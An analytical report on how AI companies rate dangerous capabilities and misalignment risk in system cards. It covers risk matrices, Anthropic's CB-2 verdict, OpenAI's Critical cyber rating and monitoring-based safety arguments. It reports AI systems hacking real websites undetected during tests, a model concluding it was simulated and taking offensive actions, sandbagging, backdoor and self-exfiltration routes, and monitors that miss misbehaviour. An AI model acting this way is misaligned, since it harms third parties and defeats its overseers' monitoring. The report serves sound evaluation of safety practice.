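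Even a grid with two rows and two columns can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. In one example, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, the grid splits both at 0.5, and risk is their product. A hazard with 0.51 on both scales falls in the top cell and gets "high", although its risk is only 0.26. A hazard with likelihood 0.49 and severity 1 has a risk of 0.49, nearly twice as large, but falls in a middle cell and gets "medium".

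Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blogger's account of the proofs, explains why better colouring can't fully fix this. Hazards of equal risk lie along a curve, but the cells have straight sides, so some curves must pass through cells of different colours. Cox therefore asked only that every risk in the top category exceed every risk in the bottom one. That requires at least three colours, because no top cell may share an edge with a bottom cell. Many matrices in use fall short of Cox's standards. JPT's *Risk management*, an article in a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most of the papers it examined contained inconsistently coloured grids, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones.

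Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst events are also the rarest. This matters for AI safety frameworks, which deal with rare catastrophes. But the problem comes from combining two quantities on a grid, which most system card ratings don't do. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 each depend on whether one ability meets one threshold. If the tests were perfect, a model that met the threshold would always be more capable in that respect than one that did not.

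Test error can still reverse the order of two models. In the invented example, if the company tests one model at 95 and another at 101 under the simple rule, the weaker model gets "meets" and the stronger one gets "does not meet" about 14% of the time. The kind of reversal Cox described could also return in ratings of expected harm or residual risk if staff sorted likelihood and severity into broad bands before combining them.

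The problem of poor resolution applies fully to system card ratings. Cox's figure of 10% is specific to grids, but a scale with two labels also has a limit. If a share *p* of models meets the threshold, the chance that two randomly chosen models have different labels is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. Once every leading model meets the threshold, as has nearly happened with OpenAI's biology rating, the chance that two leading models have different labels is zero.

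Cox also warned that different users could give the same risk opposite ratings, because they must interpret uncertain consequences for themselves. This could easily happen with AI. In the Opus 4 trial, an assessor who applied the line at 2.8 mechanically would have called the result acceptable, but Anthropic found it too close to rule out the danger. Cox's warning against using categories to decide where to spend money on protection also applies, because readers can't tell from a High rating which safeguard would help most. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by examining the possible routes to harm separately in its Safeguards Report.

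### The case for coarse labels

A company could publish only scores and margins of error instead of a label. Supporters of labels can answer that a label triggers action, is hard to dismiss, and commits the company to something others can check later.

The strongest argument for a rating is that it can require action. A score of 2.53 doesn't require anyone to act, but OpenAI may not release a model rated High without adequate safeguards. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, ChatGPT agent was the first case in which OpenAI based its argument for safety on safeguards rather than only on a lack of dangerous ability. The rating had made these protections necessary. The reviewer found them moderately robust but doubted that banning users would work, since they could open new accounts.

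Anthropic decided on the protections for Opus 4 before it knew the results, so the prospect of reaching the threshold changed the company's behaviour more than the rating itself did. A rating also stops changing what a company does once the safeguards are in place.

Labels are harder to argue away than scores only if the threshold is firm. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores beyond which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out AI R&D-4, but the company still judged the model to be below the threshold, on softer evidence. METR's agreement suggests that the judgment was right, but a less careful company could use the same kind of reasoning to dismiss a real danger. The precautionary rule offers some protection, because it requires the company to show that a model lacks the capability rather than wait for proof that the model has it. Anthropic had also made less depend on the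 judgment by promising to report on sabotage risk, to the standard required at AI R&D-4, for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It therefore had to produce the report for Opus 4.6 even though it had ruled out AI R&D-4.

Only some labels can be checked later. "Does not meet the threshold" is a definite claim that later tests or public use could disprove. Finding that the model is harmless would not disprove a precautionary "High", because OpenAI never claimed that the model was harmful.

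Weather services face a similar difficulty with coloured warnings. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) describes the lack of objective ways to verify such warnings and proposes deriving their levels from probability forecasts. Forecasters can then compare their probabilities with what happened over many storms. AI companies have few models and no series of catastrophes to compare with their ratings, and effective safeguards would hide a model's ability to cause one. They could still forecast something observable, such as the chance that a trial will show a model helping novices by a given amount, and publish the forecast before running the trial.

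## Biology and cybersecurity ratings checked against the detailed results

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Each company also had at least one important result that counted against its judgment.

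### The CB-2 verdict on Claude Mythos 5

The June summary has two caveats: the verdict was "a much less clear judgment" than before, and Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Readers can tell from these that the decision was close, but not why. Anthropic describes the tests starting on page 19.

Five of them are most directly relevant to novel weapons. People used the model in the first three, and it worked alone in the other two.

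| Test | Participants or runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crop-disease exercise | Six two-person teams, all using the model | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Biological attack planning trial | Five three-person teams | Moderate to high help at most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Chemical weapons trial | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate help overall, significantly more than from the internet alone |
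| Genetic sequence design | Eight runs, compared with 57 people | Average above the 75th percentile of the people |
| Predicting which altered viruses assemble correctly | Eight runs in each of five conditions | Highest median score of any model tested |

Each of the three exercises with human participants had only 10 to 15 people, so one unusually good or bad team could change the results. The two weapons trials also used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic had trained not to refuse. This version still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions, but any effect would have made the model look weaker than it was.

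### The crop-disease exercise

Anthropic considered the crop-disease exercise the strongest evidence for CB-2 from any single test. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imagined, engineered form of a fungal disease. Because the task was defensive, Anthropic could test advanced biology without asking anyone to plan an attack. Three biologists specialised in plant disease, including some of the world's leading experts on this fungal disease. The other three were general microbiologists.

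Independent experts graded the plans. Two of the generalist teams outscored every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, with an average of 72.5. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the teams worked 20 to 48 times faster.

The exercise comes close to testing whether a well-resourced team could do without a world-leading specialist, which is the question in the definition of CB-2. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five even if generalists and specialists using the model were equally good. The ranking therefore does not show that the generalists were better.

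For CB-2, however, it would be worrying enough if generalist teams were as good as specialist teams, and the result makes a large specialist advantage unlikely. If team scores were normally distributed and specialist teams scored one standard deviation higher on average, generalists would take the top two places only about 3% of the time.

Another weakness of the exercise is that every team had the model, so nobody knows how far behind the generalists would have been without it. The time saved is the graders' estimate, since no team did the task without the model. Planning how to protect a crop is also only part of CB-2, which includes checking that an agent works, producing it and spreading it. Anthropic first writes that access to the model appeared to have "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", which is more than six teams can establish. The evidence better supports its later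 conclusion that the model could replace specialists on "at least some tasks".

Other results pointed the same way. Several experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5 said it had supplied work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. In the sequence design task, one of the model's eight runs produced a better design than any of the 57 people did. In the virus task, earlier models scored lower when testers gave them potentially misleading data, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic had previously taken that weakness as a sign of poor scientific judgment, so it counted the improvement as evidence for CB-2.

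### Why Anthropic still decided against CB-2

Anthropic gives two main reasons for its verdict. The first is that Mythos 5 reliably combined and extended published knowledge but rarely suggested ideas that reviewers considered new. When it did go beyond the literature, people needed their own expertise to separate the promising ideas from speculation.

The second reason is poor strategic judgment. The model tended to accept the user's view of a problem, and it sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Reviewers repeatedly had to make it revise designs and timetables that were too optimistic. It occasionally made errors that would have ruined a project if nobody had caught them.

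These are good reasons, because a team without a specialist also lacks the person most likely to notice such mistakes. A model therefore hasn't replaced the expert if its work still needs expert checking. The attack planning trial supports this. None of the five teams produced a plan without critical gaps, even though each included a biologist with a doctorate and an experienced user of language models.

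Anthropic's more general arguments are weaker. It expects AI to do worse in real work than in tests, as it has seen in software engineering. This is plausible, but the objection would apply to any high score, so a company that relied on it heavily might never find that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also argues that getting the best science out of a model takes both scientific and AI expertise, but CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, which could hire people with both.

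Anthropic expects that better prompts and software would make the model less likely to invent citations or lose track of requirements over long sessions. It does not list either fault among the most important reasons for its verdict, so the verdict could still hold if both were fixed. Anthropic also could not test whether the model's biological designs would work, so they may be better or worse than they looked to the reviewers.

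The decision is reasonable on this evidence, but the detailed section is more worrying than the summary. There, Anthropic places Mythos 5 "near the border" of the threshold and thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It also thinks a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the model, though it does not believe states are prioritizing this. It rates the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty".

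The summary omits all four of these statements. The rise in risk is the most serious omission, because a reader can't infer it from a verdict of "does not cross" or from a comment about how clear the judgment was. The two caveats do give a fair impression of what the model can do.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but its safeguards reflected the caveats to that finding more than the finding itself. It added new classifiers to Fable 5, the public version, to restrict advanced biology research, and planned to offer the full biological abilities only to users it had vetted.

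### The same verdict in later cards

In the September summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", this time "with some uncertainty". This caveat is less informative than June's "much less clear" than before, which indicated that models were getting closer to the threshold. "Some uncertainty" could describe almost any judgment about a dangerous ability, so readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic had become more or less confident since June. The company released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

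In November, Anthropic also rated Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. It had now given that rating in three Mythos cards in a row, and the first of those models was already near the threshold. Anthropic may have been right each time, since a model can become much better at analysing data without having better ideas.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal test results. By September 1, after more tests, OpenAI believed that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. This conclusion needs stronger evidence than the August announcement because it is a claim about what the model can do.

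A model meets OpenAI's criteria for Critical if it can do either of two things. It can exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (well-defended) critical systems without human intervention, or it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's Safety overview explains the rating more simply, saying that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This follows the first criterion but is easier to satisfy, because the model doesn't have to find flaws of every severity or exploit critical systems. "Without a person guiding each step" also allows more human help than "without human intervention". The simpler wording is reasonable in a public summary, but a model could meet it without meeting the formal definition.

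### What OpenAI and Irregular found

Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of the tests. OpenAI ran the first two in the table. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, ran the others.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what 262 programs do without their source code, four attempts each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking 22 kinds of software like those in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 | 10 |
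| 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 34 | 86 |
| The seven hardest of those challenges | 0 | 0 |
| Ten long, multi-stage attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion tasks, average success | 51% | 52% |

Astra's most impressive-looking score, 100% on ExploitBench, is also one of the least informative. ExploitBench is a public test in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in a component of web browsers. OpenAI warns that the result may be inflated because the model could have seen information about the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one.

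OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, but OpenAI gives the scores only in a chart. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, puts Astra's score at 39.0%. That score may not be directly comparable with the one from the public test, which gives credit for partial progress and combines five attempts, but it is better evidence of how Astra handles flaws it has not seen before. Astra also discovered two unknown flaws during the new test and used them in its attacks.

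The best evidence for Critical comes from work by OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. Within 12 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account. It also broke out of a widely used web browser after 29 hours. The experts later realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it broke out of the public version after another 12 hours.

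These results are close to what the first criterion describes, but they cover only two products, and the criterion requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI withheld the products' names because their makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. This is responsible, but it means outsiders can't judge how important or well defended the products were.

The main result on the other side comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Some of its successes came in easier conditions. For example, Astra exploited an unknown flaw in a common browser, but the testers had turned off one of the browser's main protections, which a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past.

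Irregular's finding is directly relevant to the rating, because both of OpenAI's criteria concern hardened targets, but it does not refute the rating. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into systems that they considered hardened, and Irregular may mean a stricter standard by "fully hardened". Neither company defines its term precisely enough to tell. Astra also failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges. It did better on the hard ones (39%) than on the medium ones (30%), so Irregular evidently did not predict difficulty perfectly.

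OpenAI reports Irregular's finding in the detailed section of the card but leaves it out of the overview. It could have added one sentence there saying that the evidence for "well-protected systems" was mixed.

OpenAI also doesn't say, in its written account of the cybersecurity tests, what score would have counted as Critical. In the biology section of the same card, it sets an indicative threshold for each of four tests of Critical ability, and Astra fell below all four. It scored 0.528 on one of them, against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, but they let a reader see roughly how far below them the model was. The cybersecurity results show that Astra improved a great deal on GPT-5.6 Sol, but not which improvement was enough to move it from High to Critical.

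### The UK institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute published stronger outside evidence in December. The institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's earlier ranges, which represented a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges.

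According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy, the hardest of these ranges, has stronger security controls and no route that its designers planted for a model to find. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months on the range and built it with a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security, reviewed the design.

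| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra solves this network reliably. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of solving it 12 times in a row. The runs are weaker evidence about other networks, since all of them used this one.

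The tests mainly address OpenAI's second criterion, a complete new attack on a hardened target. The institute found that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. That is good evidence of new strategies, because the designers had not prepared any for the models to discover. Constantin adds that the institute thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

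The range was easier than a real company's network in at least one way, because no security team was watching for intruders. Irregular's results suggest that this may matter, since Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but no better at evasion, where it succeeded only about half the time. A well-defended company might notice a 40-hour attack, and the institute's test could not measure whether it would.

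Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. This weakens the claim that the model could have found the whole route by itself. The error could help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time only if it affected GPT-6.2 Astra alone.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, two months after OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, so the results could not have informed that rating. They are useful partly because OpenAI had already made a definite claim about its model when a government body ran a new and difficult test that could have cast doubt on that claim.

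### The rated model and the public product

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". The same caution applies to OpenAI's capability rating.

Most customers get a restricted version of Astra. When it announced the rating, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers to catch those that get through. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky face stricter limits.

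The ExploitBench results also come from this less restricted access. OpenAI states in the September 1 announcement that these results do not reflect the product's default version. Astra would normally refuse a member of the public who asked it to break into a browser.

Theft and jailbreaks are still reasons to rate the underlying model. OpenAI also plans for the possibility that the model will break into a system while working on something else, without any malicious user involved, as another OpenAI model did to Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Limiting who can ask for help with an attack would do little to prevent this, so rating only the public product would miss part of the risk.

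The name "GPT-6 Astra" is confusing for readers because it refers to both the model that OpenAI rated and the product that people use. In the overview, OpenAI mentions "the right tools and access" and stronger protections, but doesn't say that most customers lack access to the abilities behind the rating. Anthropic avoids much of this confusion by using two names, Mythos and Fable.

### How well the headlines fit the evidence

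For Mythos 5, the verdict "does not cross CB-2" understated the evidence when read alone. With its two caveats, the summary matched the detailed findings on ability. It still understated the findings on risk, because Anthropic left out that the risk was higher than for any earlier model. Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 3 Pro has a similar weakness, since it puts the cybersecurity alert beside the verdict instead of in it.

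Astra's rating in September went slightly further than the published evidence supported. OpenAI had shown that the model could defeat some hardened systems but had published little evidence that it could defeat "many", and its outside tester had seen no success against fully hardened ones. "Cannot rule out" would have been easier to defend. The UK institute's tests have since brought the evidence much closer to the rating, mainly through the second criterion. However, "Critical" still overstates what an ordinary customer can do with Astra.

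The companies' different answers may partly reflect how easily testers can prove success in each field. Testers can safely run a cyberattack on an isolated machine and see whether it works, so OpenAI could point to working attacks. Anthropic had only written plans, expert opinions and results from harmless substitute tasks, and it could not check whether the model's designs would work. Such evidence can show that a model is getting closer to CB-2, but it can hardly prove that a team could use the model to complete the whole process. If Anthropic waits for such proof, a model might cross the threshold long before the company changes its verdict.

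## One-word ratings of misalignment risk

Anthropic rates the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions in a word or two, such as "very low", and supports the rating with a long argument. This risk is harder to test than a capability, such as breaking into a web browser, because it also depends on what the model tends to do, what access people give it and whether anyone would catch the model in time.

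### Why misalignment gets a word

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but some of its models already meet it. Nearly every new flagship model would therefore be rated "threshold met", whether or not it was trustworthy. To be useful, a rating has to describe how much risk remains.

Anthropic can no longer base its rating of misalignment risk only on what its models are unable to do. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how the company built its first full argument about this risk, for Claude Opus 4. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Bowman concluded that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them. Anthropic therefore also had to argue that the models were unlikely to try, and that someone would probably notice if they did.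 *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the resulting risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contains a short example of such an argument. Because Fable 5 was open to everyone, Anthropic considered two further ways the model could do serious harm: undermining research at another AI developer, and undermining decisions inside a major government. For each, Anthropic gave three reasons for reassurance. It graded two "moderate" and the third, monitoring, "weak", because it sees little of what happens at other organisations. It then rated the overall risk "very low", without a rule for deriving that rating from the grades. Several moderate protections can add up to a strong one if they fail independently, but Anthropic did not estimate how often any of them would fail.

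### The claims behind August's "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has the most formal version of the argument. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that the company uses only internally. Anthropic defines the risk as the catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behaviour after accounting for safeguards. The report lists eight routes to such harm. Besides the two above, a model might hold back effort on safety research, sabotage that research, hide backdoors in code, corrupt the training data of later models, copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission.

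Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. For each kind, the expected harm is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The factors get words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed, but expected harm is low | Likely |
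| Unknown, across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, stated with less confidence | Likely |

Two more claims cover what the table leaves out. One is that the eight routes include enough of the danger, and the other is that the risk from deliberately planted misalignment is "low".

Most of the argument depends on a further claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic often infers that a problem is unlikely because it has not seen it, which works only if the models could not have hidden the problem. Mowshowitz's review of the document, *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company accepts that many of its other claims fail if the one about covert abilities is false.

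Mowshowitz makes a related objection to the second row of the table. Severe misalignment across many situations could stay unknown only if Anthropic's checks missed it, and those checks would then probably fail to limit the harm too. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 5% chance, and "somewhat likely" means safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm. The expected loss is then 2% of the harm such a model could do. If the safeguards would prevent only 10%, because the model has already got past them, the expected loss is 4.5%. Accepting the objection therefore more than doubles the estimate for this part of the risk, but the estimate stays small as long as "very unlikely" is right.

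Anthropic's monitoring partially supports the claims about safeguards. Automated monitors check most employees' use of the models, though they only sample some kinds of use, and researchers review about 50 suspicious records by hand each week. A second filter reduces the number of false alarms about 185-fold, but according to Mowshowitz, it also discards most of the real problems in two cases.

Anthropic concluded that its claims probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Mowshowitz agrees with the choice and argues that "very low" could never have been right, since the risk from planted misalignment was already "low" and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. The argument holds if "low" means the same in both places, which nobody can check without a definition. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

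### What "low" means

Mowshowitz calls the conclusion "kind of vibey" because he knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic's June section on alignment risk contains no probability or time period. The company may not have a number to give. It wrote that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for automated research, another danger in the August report.

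Intelligence agencies met this problem decades ago. In 1951 the CIA's estimators called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent had meant about a 65% chance, but colleagues who had approved the same sentence had meant anything from 20% to 80%. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) argued that the agency's analysts should use a few expressions of likelihood with consistent meanings. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a CIA survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and much disagreement about other terms. Kent's attempt to attach numbers to the words did not prevail.

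The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defines its likelihood terms numerically. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33%, and "very unlikely" below 10%.

In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the terms this way. People read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each term conveyed. One group had no guidance, and another could consult the official definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, either the panel's own or a narrower one. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, an account of the work, reports that estimates agreed most with the official meanings when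 the numbers were in the sentence, less when people had to look up the definitions, and least when they had no guidance. Agreement was also lower for the more extreme terms.

Budescu's team later repeated the comparison with 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, interpreting "very likely" as too low and "very unlikely" as too high. Printing the numerical range in the sentence partly corrected this. In figures that Budescu (2016) presented to the panel, about 19% of answers matched the official meaning of "very likely" when readers had only the definitions, and about 37% did when the sentence included the range. For "very unlikely", the share rose from about 16% to 32%. Budescu recommended that the panel always print a numerical range with the word.

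These experiments did not test "very low risk", but they suggest that many readers would take it to mean a larger risk than Anthropic has in mind. Other research has found that people also read a higher probability into a phrase when the outcome is very bad. Unlike the panel's readers, Anthropic's have no definitions to consult. Anthropic could reasonably object that a precise figure would imply knowledge it doesn't have, but it could give a wide range instead. For example, "between one in 10,000 and one in 100 over the next year" would convey great uncertainty while still ruling out many possible readings of "low".

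Numbers would also make it easier to see how hedges combine. Anthropic's main argument that safeguards are likely to prevent harm has four steps:

1. A misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts.
2. Many of them would probably happen where Anthropic monitors.
3. Anthropic would probably detect at least one.
4. It would then probably prevent the catastrophe.

If each step has a 66% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, all four hold only 19% of the time. Each step needs about a 90% chance for the conclusion to be "likely" on the panel's scale. Anthropic may well think its steps are that strong, but "likely" can describe a 66% chance as well as a 90% chance.

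### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic used "very low" from its 2025 pilot report until the summer of 2026, usually with a qualification.

| Date | Subject | Rating as published |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
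| June 9, 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Low" in the summary, "very low" in the detailed section |
| June 25, 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Very low" in both places |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model | "Low" |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "Low rather than very low" |

Readers could learn nothing about the model from the June correction, because Anthropic only made the summary match the detailed section. The uncorrected wording was not strictly false, since a very low risk is also a low one. METR (2025) reviewed the pilot report and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low", but readers can't tell from the word alone whether METR meant something less reassuring than "very low". Budescu advised the climate panel to remove overlaps between its categories.

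Even the corrected summary omits the detailed verdict's finding that the risk was higher than for models before Mythos Preview. In the launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also used the word "low", but to describe the level of misaligned behaviour in automated tests rather than the risk of catastrophe.

The change from "very low" to "low" in August followed a series of security failures. Some of Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during cybersecurity tests, and Mowshowitz counts three incidents in which they hacked real websites. US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. On July 24, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a system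 card that still relied on Fable 5's "very low" rating.

In one incident, Mythos 5 recognised in its reasoning that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then concluded it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions. The company called the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to poor operational security, "motivated reasoning", and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

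The incidents are weak evidence that the models have hidden goals, but stronger evidence against the assumption that Anthropic would promptly notice serious misbehaviour. Much of the August argument depends on that assumption. The incidents don't refute the argument outright, because they happened during tests, while the monitoring Anthropic describes mainly covers employees' use of the models.

In September, Anthropic attributed the "low" rating for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to its "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), from the news site Axios, had described the August change as a rise in risk. Both descriptions can be right. Suppose Anthropic had been 99% sure of an argument that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and thought the chance would be 10% if the argument were wrong. Its overall estimate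 would be about 0.2%. If its confidence in the argument fell to 95%, the estimate would rise to about 0.6%, even though no model had changed.

Mythos 5.1 did somewhat better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, despite what September's rating might suggest. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also decided in August that the risk in February had been "low" rather than "very low", so the danger was not necessarily lower at the start of the year.

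According to Mowshowitz's review of the November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again rated misalignment risk as low. Because "low" has no stated limits, the risk could have risen or fallen considerably without changing the rating.

### OpenAI's comparison with the previous model

OpenAI does not give misalignment risk a one-word rating. The Safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. The evidence for this includes new tests of whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within the scope of its task. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol.

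A comparison like this is easier to test than "very low" because anyone with the records could recount the flags. But the overview does not give the counts. If Sol had 20 flags and Astra 10, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten between two equally aligned models. If the counts were 2,000 and 1,000, chance would not plausibly explain the gap, and serious misbehaviour would still be fairly common.

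A model that behaves better can still pose more risk. If it misbehaves half as often per task but people give it three times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises by half. A more capable model can also do more damage in each incident. For example, Mythos Preview did better on alignment tests than earlier Claude models, but Anthropic rated it as riskier.

OpenAI reports in the same overview that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's. This weakens the evidence from the simulation, because the number of flags depends both on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor detects it. If each model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra gets half as many flags without being any better aligned.

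Such a large drop in detection is an extreme assumption. If the monitor's success rate fell only from 80% to 70%, half as many flags would still mean that misbehaviour had fallen by about 43%. OpenAI's other alignment tests also suggest that the improvement is real. The effect on the simulation depends on how much the monitor relied on the model's reasoning. If it mostly flagged visible actions, such as deleting files without permission, reasoning that was harder to monitor would have made little difference. OpenAI does not separate flags based on reasoning from flags based on actions in the overview.

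## Comparing ratings between companies and over time

In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. OpenAI's threshold is much lower, so the two verdicts don't show that its model is better at speeding up research. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, scores the two models roughly the same.

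### What each threshold requires

In OpenAI's framework, a model is High if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

Anthropic's threshold is for AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams". Its September card for Mythos 5.1 gives two ways to meet it. One is that its models can "fully substitute for all Research Scientists and Research Engineers at Anthropic", at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably as a result of automation. The July 2026 policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

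| Company and threshold | What it takes | Latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A strong engineering assistant for every researcher | GPT-6.2 Astra: met |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replacing all its researchers, or doubling the pace of progress | Mythos 5.2: not met |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | GPT-6.2 Astra: rated High, not Critical |
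| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | Gemini 4 Argon: no significant end-to-end acceleration |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Automating any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Gemini 4 Argon: AI automates parts of the work, with people still involved |

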